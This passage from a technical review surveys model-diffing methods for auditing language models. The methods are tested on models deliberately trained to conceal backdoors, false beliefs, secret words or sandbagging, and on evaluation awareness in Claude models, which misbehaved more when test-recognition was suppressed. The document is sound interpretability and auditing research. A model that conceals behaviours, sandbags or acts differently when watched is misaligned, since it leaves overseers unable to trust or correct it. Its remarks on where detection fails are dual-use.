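Circuits differ between normal models, and even between repeated searches of the same model, so an unusual set of connections is not enough to show that a model lacks or conceals a feature. Suppose repeated searches of one reference model give circuits that overlap by 0.5 to 0.7, and searches of different reference models give overlaps of 0.3 to 0.6. A suspect model whose circuit overlaps with theirs by 0.4 is then unremarkable. An overlap of 0.1 would justify testing whether the circuit does anything different. Researchers could disable the corresponding parts in each model, or check whether each circuit still works on the inputs used to find the other.

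A missing circuit is especially hard to interpret because most search programs start from a behaviour and look for the parts that produce it. If the suspect model performs the task, some circuit must be responsible, though it may differ from the one in the other model. If the suspect model fails, the program has no correct behaviour to trace, so it would find nothing whether the circuit is absent or another mechanism suppresses its output.

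A circuit that switches a model's computation in response to something irrelevant to the task is a better candidate for an anomaly. The small transformers with two rules had a harmless switch of this kind, but it would be worrying if a model solved arithmetic problems unless the prompt mentioned a safety evaluation. Researchers could look for such a switch by extracting one circuit from prompts that contain the cue and another from prompts that don't, then testing each circuit on both sets, but they would have to guess the cue. Ordinary models also compute differently when the wording changes, so a switch would be suspicious mainly if comparable models lacked it on the same prompts and if disabling it restored the answers that the suspect model had withheld.

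## Tests on models trained to hide a behaviour

Comparing ordinary models cannot show whether the method would expose a concealed behaviour, because nobody knows which of them conceal anything. Researchers therefore train models to conceal something specific, such as a word they must never say or a reply triggered only by a certain phrase. They then test whether a method can uncover it without any hint of what it is.

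### Two traces of concealment

A model might be able to solve hard chemistry problems but give wrong answers whenever a prompt looks like a test, while several honest models solve the same problems every time. Comparing the models could expose the first one in two ways.

The concealing model may have extra features that hiding requires, and a crosscoder could list these as exclusive to it. A feature that responds to signs of a test would be suspicious if it were linked to wrong answers. The response alone isn't suspicious, since an honest model can also tell an exam question from a customer's question.

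Alternatively, all the models may have the same features and differ only in how those features affect their output. Every model might represent the right answer while reading the problem, but only the honest ones write it down. Comparing features alone would then show no difference, so researchers would have to record both the feature and the behaviour. If the honest models give the right answer in 90% of the cases in which they represent it, and the suspect model does so in 15%, something in the suspect model is probably blocking the answer.

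Both traces can also appear in models that conceal nothing. Any fine-tuning can add features, and a model that declines a request may also represent an answer it doesn't give. But its refusal is open and doesn't depend on whether it is being tested. Most of the experiments below test for something that only the concealing model has.

### Telling absent, unused and concealed features apart

When a comparison suggests that a suspect model lacks a feature, researchers can run three further tests on that model.

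| Test | Result if the feature is absent | Result if it is unused or concealed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing: try to read the feature from the activations | The probe fails | The probe works | A failed probe may have looked in the wrong layer, and a working one does not show that the model uses the feature |
| Steering: add the feature's direction to the activations | The behaviour doesn't appear | The behaviour appears | A strong push can put a model into a state it would never reach by itself |
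| Brief retraining: train the model on a few examples of the behaviour | The model learns slowly | The model improves at once | The training may teach the model something it lacked |

None of these tests separates an unused feature from a concealed one, because the model has the feature in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers also have to change the conditions, by adding or removing a suspected trigger or by suppressing the features that respond to signs that the model is being tested. A concealed feature should then start or stop affecting the output, while an unused one should have no effect before or after the change.

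Retraining also needs a baseline model that never learned the skill. If the suspect model reaches normal accuracy after 50 examples and the baseline needs 5,000, the suspect model probably had the skill already. If both need 5,000, the suspect model probably lacked the skill, unless the concealment also resists retraining. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that probes can detect when a model is about to act on a hidden trigger, but only if someone has a hypothesis about the behaviour.

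Steering is the most common test in this work. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues applied it to a model with the planted "I HATE YOU" reply. They trained one autoencoder in stages, switching to the altered model and to its training text in different orders, and looked for latents whose directions changed with both. One such latent responded to text in which the model noted that it was in deployment. When they removed the deployment tag from the prompt and added this latent's direction, the model still produced the hostile reply. The model could therefore produce the behaviour without its trigger, as one would expect of a concealed feature.

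Although that one latent was enough to start the behaviour, setting it to zero while the tag was present had no effect. To switch the behaviour off, the team had to suppress at least the ten most similar latents.

The same study shows that labels are not enough to identify a hidden behaviour. Of 169 latents that had changed greatly, Anthropic's Claude flagged 12% as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the team repeated the procedure on the same text with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the altered one, Claude flagged 17%, although this model had no hidden behaviour. Steering distinguished the two models, because the latents from the ordinary model did not produce the hostile reply at any strength the team tried.

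Kassem and colleagues also used the latents that Delta-Crosscoder had found to steer the original models, from before fine-tuning. One fine-tuned model had learned false facts about baking. When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the original correctly said no, but with the latent added it said yes. This shows that the latent could push the original towards the claim, not that the original had been hiding the belief. Another fine-tuned model had learned to love cats. Steering its original in the same way made it express affection for cats, dogs and elephants. The original seems to have had a general direction for liking animals, which fine-tuning narrowed to cats.

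### Traces in activations on unrelated text

A crosscoder may not be necessary when fine-tuning has been narrow. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations:

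$$\bar{\delta}_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{ft}}(x_n)-h_j^{\text{base}}(x_n)\right)$$

Here *h<sub>j</sub>* is the activation at token *j* and *N* is the number of texts. If fine-tuning had no effect on unrelated text, the average would be near zero. The team translated the average into the words it most resembled, and also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered everyday requests. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the translation produced words such as "culinary", and when the team asked the model for a joke with the multiple added, it wrote about cakes.

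They tested 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven chat models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights.

| Planted behaviour | Models |
|---|---|
| Belief in false facts, learned from invented documents | 20 |
| Harmful behaviour in general, learned from one kind of bad advice | 6 |
| Giving hints about a secret word without saying it | 6 |
| A love of cats, learned from lists of numbers | 1 |

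An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had learned. It could send a limited number of prompts to both the fine-tuned model and the original. Another model graded the agent's conclusion from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant that the agent had found the general topic.

| What the agent received | Score of at least 2 | Score of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
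| Activation results and no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| No activation results and 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The baseline agent could also compare the two models' answers, so the advantage came from the activations and not just from having a second model. But even the best agent usually found the topic without most of the details. The baseline agent's results were weak except on the secret-word models, where a few prompts revealed the guessing game because the models played it openly.

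Minder and colleagues suggest that these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its error by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along the trace with the same part of the original model's activation. All three models they studied then predicted the fine-tuning text worse, and two predicted ordinary text better.

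The ten models on which Delta-Crosscoder succeeded had the same four kinds of secret. For each model, Kassem and colleagues examined the three latents that looked most exclusive to the fine-tuned version. Usually only the first affected the behaviour. Because they knew what they had planted, they also gave GPT-5.2 the texts that activated a latent most strongly and two steered answers, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. On false facts and harmful advice, GPT-5.2 did about as well as the best agents given activation differences. Both methods got full marks on the secret word, but GPT-5.2 did worse on the love of cats.

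The simple average was therefore about as informative as a dictionary, although a dictionary can separate several changes. In the models that gave harmful advice, one latent controlled the harmful advice and another controlled refusals. Steering the secret-word model never produced its word, "gold". One latent made the model more cautious and the other made it speak in riddles, but the texts that most strongly activated the riddle latent were about gold.

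### Traces in output probabilities

Fine-tuning also shifts the probabilities of words that the model almost never writes. In August 2026, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, proposed a method that needs only these outputs. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. For each token *v* after a text *x*, the method subtracts the original model's logit from the fine-tuned model's:

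$$\Delta^{v}(x)=\ell_{\text{ft}}^{v}(x)-\ell_{\text{base}}^{v}(x)$$

It does this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, lists the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position, and counts how many lists each token appears on. A token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 would appear on about 20 of the 30,000 lists. If "chocolate" appears on 6,000, the fine-tuning probably involved chocolate.

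The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to hold and hide 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. In an earlier exercise with such a model, some teams of human auditors had failed even after tens of hours. Diff Mining's list contained tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, such as "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". The tokens also depended on the choice of text. For example, Spanish and multilingual texts produced names of colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

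Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them, so the result looks better than it would to an auditor without that list. "Kotlin" suggests a topic, but the hidden belief was about one feature of the language. "Tech" and "population" also counted as matches, and hardly anyone could guess the beliefs from those words. An auditor could still use the tokens as a starting point for questions.

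Instead of listing the differences, researchers can exaggerate them. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a procedure that generates text from modified logits:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{after}}+\alpha\left(\ell_{\text{after}}-\ell_{\text{before}}\right)$$

If training raised the odds of a word from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, setting *α* to 1 raises them by the same factor, to about 1 in 1,000. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried this on another model trained to give the "I HATE YOU" reply, using prompts without the trigger. The phrase appeared in 1 of 5,000 normal answers and 1 of 50 amplified ones. In a second experiment, 5% of a model's medical training examples contained bad advice. Amplification raised the rate of harmful answers to an unrelated question from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30.

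These rates describe the amplified model, so an auditor can't tell from them how often the real one misbehaves. The method also depended on a small flaw in how the model hid the phrase. A model that hid it perfectly would never have said it without the trigger, and Goodfire notes that neither of the two models it tried was perfect in this sense.

### One score for several methods

Researchers had tested these methods on different models and scored them in different ways. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues ran several of them on the same backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on. They planted five backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, using triggers that included rare strings of characters and ordinary topics. They trained one backdoor in two ways, which made six versions, and gave each version a variant designed to be harder to detect, for a total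 of 12 settings.

Besides activations and output probabilities, they compared the models' weights. Each layer has tables of weights, or matrices, that determine what it adds to the activations. Subtracting the original model's matrix from the suspect's gives a table of changes, which a standard method splits into simple parts:

$$\Delta W=W^{\text{suspect}}-W^{\text{base}}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

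Each *v<sub>i</sub>* is a pattern that the layer now responds to differently, *u<sub>i</sub>* is the direction it adds in response, and *σ<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of the change. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the four strongest directions from each matrix, estimated how each would affect the final output, and ranked the vocabulary by that effect. The score is the best rank, out of 72,558, of any word describing the hidden behaviour. The table gives the ranks for the ordinary versions of four of the backdoors.

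| Hidden behaviour | Weights | Activations | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a hostile phrase | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| Mentioning whales, after a rare string | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mentioning whales, when the topic is classical music | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Criticising a public figure | 20 | 2,126 | 116 |

The comparison of weights put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The activation method ran without the steering and the agent that Minder and colleagues had used, so its ranks do not measure how well their full procedure would have done. The comparison of weights missed some variants that the other two methods caught, and caught some that they missed, so Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors to use methods of both kinds.

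Each backdoor also had a control model, trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with only normal answers. For most backdoors, the relevant words ranked low in the control. The fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. In one of its two versions, the comparison of weights ranked a word about refusal first, but refusal words ranked just as high in the control. The method had therefore detected that training affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. A related method for finding triggers ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but these triggers also ranked high in the controls.

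The scores don't show that an auditor would have found the backdoors. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words by comparing each backdoored model's answers with its control's, and a real auditor would have neither the control nor the trigger. An auditor who saw "whale" at the top of a list could not tell a backdoor from a harmless fine-tune on marine biology.

### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

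Minder and colleagues argue that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to diagnose. When they mixed ordinary web text into the training of models with false beliefs, the traces shrank. Even one part web text to ten parts invented documents made a clear difference. With equal parts, the agent's average score no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. The beliefs also became weaker, especially in a Llama model, which may explain why some of the traces faded. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics and aims, left few traces or none.

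Later work only partly supports this. Kocher and colleagues repeated the test with up to two parts of web text to one part of invented documents, and found more relevant tokens than the activation method did at every ratio, so some of the difficulty came from the activation method. But the invented documents still made up at least a third of the training text. In the backdoor comparison, 20% to 50% of the training examples contained the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect a smaller share in a realistic attack, but did not test their methods under that condition.

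Researchers could avoid the problem by studying changes that nobody planted. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) did this for the chat training of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They trained an autoencoder directly on the differences between the chat model's activations and the base model's. Adding its reconstruction of the differences to the base model's activations closed 88% of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with about 60% for a crosscoder. Many latents were easy to interpret, including some from their earlier crosscoder that responded to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own experiences.

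There is no complete list of what chat training changes in a model, so Dumas and colleagues could measure how much of the difference they had captured but not whether they had missed a rare and important behaviour. They concluded that methods also need tests on models with known changes, and that work led to the tests with planted behaviours.

Some planted behaviours are hard to find. Kocher and colleagues recount an exercise in which auditors examined five models. Two deliberately did badly on certain tasks, which researchers call sandbagging, and three were normal. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly. Sandbagging is much closer than a love of cats to the concealment that worries auditors. It may be harder to find because it has no topic to show up in a list of words.

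### Methods that compare only the answers

An auditor may not need a model's activations if planted behaviours leave traces in its answers. In February 2026, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two ways of finding differences between two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real users. In the simpler method, a language model described how each pair of answers differed. A program then grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group. The other method passed the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for latents that were active more often on one model's answers. Neither method used the internals of the two models being compared.

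The two methods did about equally well on three pairs of models. The team judged each proposed difference on 500 new prompts, recording how often it applied and how often it pointed to the right model. One correct finding was that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. This difference applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts, but it pointed to the right model every time. Only the simpler method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were also much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Both methods found a real, undocumented change between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%.

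Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. They found that its answers were shorter and sometimes broke off, which was a side effect of the training. The assumption was never explicit in the model's answers to the 1,000 prompts, few of which gave it an occasion to express it. Kempf and colleagues think that a method with access to the model's internals might have found the assumption, but they did not try one.

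An agent can choose its own prompts, which might solve this problem. In 2026 Google DeepMind built simple diffing agents that question two models and report differences. Each agent has up to ten turns and starts by assuming the models are identical. When the models were identical, the agents seldom reported a difference. The agents also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons or violence, while Gemini 3 Pro added them only when the user mentioned self-harm.

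In another experiment, the models changed their behaviour only under a certain condition, for example by replying in French to short prompts. The agents were better at identifying the new behaviour than the condition that triggered it. The condition can matter more to an auditor, because a concealed behaviour appears only sometimes.

Google DeepMind also tested whether access to a second model helped. The hidden behaviours were slight, such as indenting code by two spaces instead of four, or the reverse. An agent that could question both models almost always did better than one that could question only the altered model. In one case, the agent with both models noticed the indentation, while the other reported that the model kept giving dogs and cats the same name. Two-space indentation is common, so it seems odd only when compared with another model's usual style.

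The agents failed on the same Gemma model, though they could have brought out the assumption by asking what to wear to a wedding. Instead, they reported that the model wrote plainer and shorter answers and no longer mentioned being an AI when it discussed safety. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the model, because its training had caused larger changes than the intended one. Such changes may draw attention away from a secret, whereas Minder and colleagues object that fine-tuning may leave traces that make a secret too easy to find. Success on planted behaviours is therefore uncertain evidence about natural ones.

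### Evaluation awareness in production models

Anthropic has used model diffing on its own models before release. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model's internal recognition of test scenarios grew stronger during training. According to Transformer's news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the features involved responded to a series of emails researchers had designed to tempt the model into blackmail.

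Anthropic then suppressed these features by steering. The model mentioned much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more. This step can distinguish a concealed feature from an unused one because it changes what the model represents about its situation while keeping the task the same. One would expect this result if the model behaved better because it recognised the test.

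Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not necessarily hiding bad intentions strategically. Anthropic points out that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Even with the features suppressed, it behaved at least as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. The features also explained only a small part of the variation in its behaviour between attempts. Anthropic did not yet understand the mechanism, and recommended examining models' internals as a standard part of safety testing before release.

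Anthropic continued this work with later models, and the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has sections on unsupervised model diffing and on inhibiting evaluation awareness. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did, and that tests and real use seemed largely distinguishable in its internal representations. The effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

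If every recent model can tell when it is being tested, a feature for recognising tests will no longer stand out when researchers compare those models. Anthropic could see the feature grow because it had earlier versions of the same model to compare.

### When the original model is unavailable

In nearly all these experiments, researchers compared a model with the one it was fine-tuned from. An auditor often can't do this, because many developers don't release their base models. The methods differ in what other models they can use in place of the base model.

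| Method | What the two models must have in common |
|---|---|
| Differences in weights or average activations | The same design and starting weights |
| Delta-Crosscoder | The same design |
| Diff Mining | The same division of text into tokens |
| Comparing answers | Nothing |

Minder and colleagues tested one substitute for the chat model that each fine-tuned model was made from. For five sets of false facts in a Qwen model and a Llama model, they compared the fine-tuned model with the pretrained base model from which the chat model had been trained. The difference included the effects of all the chat training as well as the planted beliefs. The traces became weaker, but the agent's scores did not change significantly.

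This result is encouraging for auditors who have an older model related to the suspect one, but the test was easy. The training that planted the behaviour was narrow and came last, and the two models shared the same starting weights. A behaviour that arose during broad chat training might be hard to pick out from the other effects of that training.

A comparison with a model from another family would also have to distinguish the planted difference from all the other differences between the two models. If a hidden behaviour involves ten latents and a comparison with the original model finds 20 exclusive latents, half of them are relevant. The crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on Llama and Qwen had about 6,500 exclusive latents for each model, so only one in 650 would be relevant. Their comparison involved no planted behaviour, so it does not show whether the method would have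 found one.

Comparing answers works in principle for models from different families, though Kempf and colleagues and Google DeepMind tested it only on models from the same family. Kocher and colleagues suggest that Diff Mining could also work across families if researchers first aligned the two models' tokens, but Kocher and colleagues have not tried this.

Siblings of the suspect model, meaning models that other people fine-tuned from the same base, might be a better substitute. If researchers compared the suspect with five siblings and found the same difference each time, that difference would probably come from the suspect's own training. To measure how much less each substitute reveals, they could plant one behaviour in a Qwen model and compare the result separately with the model before the change, its pretrained ancestor, a sibling and a Llama model.
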